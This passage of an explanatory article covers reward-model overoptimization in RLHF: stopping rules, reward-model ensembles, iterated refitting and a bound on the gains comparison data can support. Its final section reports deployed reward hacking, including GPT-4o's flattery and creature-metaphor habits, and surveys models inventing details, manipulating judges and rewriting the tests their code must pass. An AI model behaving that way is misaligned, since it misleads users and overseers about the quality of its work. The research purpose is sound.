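|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All six hours in use | 2 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Fully optimized | 0 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

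While the tutor has spare time, it adds some of each activity and both rewards rise. Once the hours run out, it can raise the fitted reward only by replacing explanation with practice, and every hour it replaces lowers the true reward by 1.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop. Let θ be the largest angle that might separate the true reward from the fitted one, when both are drawn as arrows in this space. (The angle is closely related to the STARC distance.) Training should stop as soon as

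(gain in fitted reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the fitted reward's arrow)

In the tutor example, the angle is 37 degrees and the arrow's length is 2.24, so the threshold is 1.34. The tutor gains 2.24 per unit of distance until the hours run out and 0.71 afterwards, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops it at the best point on its path. It still earns only 8, when six hours of explanation would have earned 12. The rule also depends on an accurate estimate of the angle. An analyst who believed that the angle was at most 15 degrees would set the threshold at 0.58, and the tutor would continue past the best point.

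In small simulated worlds with randomly generated rewards, Karwowski and colleagues found that true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. When given the correct angle, their stopping rule prevented every fall. But it stopped many runs that would have kept improving, and lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. They recommend it only where avoiding a fall is essential. Someone training a chatbot would also have to estimate the angle, perhaps by paying experts to judge a sample of the model's behavior.

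### Using several reward models

Reward models fitted to the same data with different random seeds make somewhat different mistakes, so a low score from one can indicate that another has scored the answer too high. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested groups of five such models, again with a larger gold model in place of people. They combined the five scores by averaging them, taking the lowest, or averaging them and subtracting a penalty for disagreement.

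In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, using the lowest score from several reward models, or penalizing disagreement among them, kept true reward from falling and left it up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model. Randomly flipping a quarter of the labels, to imitate disagreement between human raters, increased the advantage to as much as 75%, but averaging the models' scores was no longer enough to prevent the fall. With reinforcement learning, both methods also needed a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

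Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using real human comparisons. They fitted 25 reward models of each size for each task. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models with separate pretraining (the initial training on general text) disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. The disagreements grew as they trained a policy using one of the models.

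For summaries, they measured how often the chosen summary beat one from the original model:

| What chose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| A single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five reward models with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five reward models with separate pretraining | 90.0% |

The judge was a larger reward model fitted to the same human data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. A language model that had not learned from those data also favored the groups of five, but its judgments showed more overoptimization in the policies trained by reinforcement learning.

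Eisenstein and colleagues also found errors that all five reward models shared. In the data on helpful answers, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the source. When the aim was factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that can be wrong. All five reward models scored these changes as improvements, so comparing their scores did not reveal the errors.

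Averaging five networks worked in McKinney and colleagues' two-room world because they rarely made the same error in the same place. The protection Coste and colleagues describe needs at least one member of the group that does not overrate the bad answer. But every member learned from data in which people slightly preferred longer summaries, and all of them extended that preference too far.

New comparisons can correct a shared error, because people then judge the overlong summaries. Gao and colleagues calculated that if developers refit the reward model k times on the way to a total distance d, and the coefficients stay the same, true reward increases by β × d × log k. Going from one round to three would then add as much as going from three to nine. They expected the formula to fail for a large number of rounds, and *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that it fails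 after only a few. In simulations with a gold model, overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and overoptimization never fully disappeared. Restarting from the original policy in every round was the most reliable approach, though it left less room for optimization.

### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad and colleagues derived one in September 2026 from a very simple model. The model has a large collection of possible answers, whose true rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The analyst has M comparisons between pairs of answers, chosen without knowing the rewards or which prompt will come up. A policy that ignores the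 comparisons earns μ on average. Aouad and colleagues ask how much more a policy can earn if it uses them and stays within a KL budget of K.

One half of the proof concerns the budget. For any quantity f and any two distributions P and Q,

average of f under P ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + log(average of e^f under Q)

Let P describe the policy that uses the data, let Q describe the policy that ignores them, and let f be t(R − μ), where R is the reward of the chosen answer and t is any positive number. Under Q the choice has nothing to do with the reward, so R is an ordinary normal variable and the last term is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

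gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This explains why true reward at first grows with the square root of the KL divergence.

The other half concerns the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the analyst knows nothing about the rest, so choosing one of those earns μ on average. Of the compared answers, at most 2pM are relevant to the prompt on average. The most that any policy could do is pick the best of them. Let Z be how far that best answer's reward lies above μ, or zero if none is above it. Then e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over the relevant answers, so its average is at most (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t leads to the same expression as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K. Together, the two halves give

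gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

Aouad and colleagues also proved that an analyst who chooses the pairs well can get within a constant factor of this limit, for example by comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers. The same upper limit applies if the labels contain random Bradley-Terry errors.

If all the data are relevant to each prompt (p = 1), going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the data ceiling by only about 8%, from 5.16σ to 5.59σ. The useful KL budget grows by only about 2.3 nats, from 13.3 to 15.6. If one answer in a thousand is relevant, the same increase in data raises the ceiling by 17%, but from a lower start of 3.58σ.

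The ceiling does not explain why true reward falls. An ideal reward model would score each answer by its expected true reward given the comparisons, and optimizing that score harder would never lower true reward on average. True reward would level off once the information in the comparisons was used up. Real reward models make errors, and the bound does not limit how much those errors lower true reward past the peak.

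To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and fitted reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The comparisons covered up to 1,000 prompts, with 300 pairs of answers for each. For 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 answers each and found the number of samples at which the gold reward peaked. They repeated this for ten dataset sizes between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and fitted four curves to the peaks. These are the shares of the variation that each curve explained for the smallest reward model:

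| Peak reward grows with | Error-free labels | Labels with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| log M | 99.0% | 95.4% |
| √M | 80.3% | 77.5% |
| M | 57.1% | 53.7% |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root. They don't settle whether growth follows log M or √(log M), at least for the smallest model. For the two larger models with error-free labels, statistical tests favored √(log M). If the fitted curves continued to hold, going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons would add about 30% as much improvement as going from 600 to 300,000 under √(log M), and about 37% as much under log M. Either way, supporting harder optimization with the same kind of comparisons takes many more of them.

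The tests support the shape of the formula better than the reasoning behind it. In the simple model, comparisons carry no information about answers outside the data. But the evaluation used new prompts and new answers, so the reward models must have learned something general about what makes an answer good. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough stand-in for this ability to generalize. Gold rewards for the same prompt were also somewhat skewed rather than normally distributed. Like the experiment by Gao and colleagues, this one is limited because even the labels with errors came from a consistent judge who sometimes made mistakes. Aouad and colleagues leave to later work tests with human preferences and tests that train the policy instead of selecting or reweighting its answers.

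### Reward hacking in deployed models

Reward hacking means scoring well on a reward by exploiting its errors. Companies have found it in chatbots used by millions of people. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and users complained that it had begun to flatter them. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

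According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article about the episode, OpenAI's offline tests did not detect the flattery. Some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but the company launched it because users had responded well in A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users.

The episode fits the general account, in which training amplifies whatever a reward wrongly favors. But it doesn't reproduce the curve that Gao and colleagues measured, because they optimized a fixed reward harder, whereas OpenAI changed the mixture of rewards. The users' ratings also raise a problem that experiments with a gold model don't reveal. People may approve of each flattering answer and still dislike a chatbot that always flatters them. If the same users did both, their judgments depended on how the question was asked, and no single reward could match all of those judgments.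 Alternatively, some users may have enjoyed the flattery while others complained.

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures unusually often, a pattern that came to light in 2026. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after that model's launch. OpenAI traced the pattern to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward signal had accidentally favored metaphors about creatures. This personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so its responses contained about 78 times as many on average as other responses did. A feedback loop in training then spread the pattern to the other styles.

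OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the faulty reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never had that personality. A laboratory curve that averages true reward over all prompts would barely show this habit, because most of the affected answers were probably still good. It also would not show the habit spreading from one style to another, or from one model to its successor.

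Policies exploit different errors depending on the reward model. In controlled experiments, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found that policies trained on one reward model learned to invent specific details, while policies trained on another learned to deflect. Each reward model had favored something it couldn't verify. Flattery persisted but did not grow, and the paper conjectures that it would grow under a reward model that favors agreement. User ratings may have increased flattery in GPT-4o.

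In the same experiments, two general-purpose remedies, penalizing length and combining reward models from different families, lowered the quality of the answers as rated by a separate judge. The second result suggests that more varied ensembles may not remove the errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found. Frequent audits with mild penalties raised quality, but rare audits with severe penalties barely helped, even though the expected penalty was the same.

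*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys a much wider range of cases. The mildest are padded and flattering answers. In others, a model makes up reasoning to support its answer, manipulates the judge that scores it, or rewrites the tests its code has to pass. Many of the more serious cases involve automatic checks instead of a reward fitted to human judgments.

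The laboratory curves describe padding best, because the reward model's errors are fixed and the policy gradually drifts into them. Manipulating a judge is different, because a capable model could target the judge's weakness directly. Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak to do this, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

They also pointed out that a small, targeted change can alter behavior substantially while using little of a KL budget. Suppose a model behaves exactly as before on 999 prompts out of 1,000, and on the remaining one always does something it used to do 1% of the time. Its average KL divergence from the original is less than 0.005 nats, far below the 2.8 nats at which true reward peaked in the best-of-n example.
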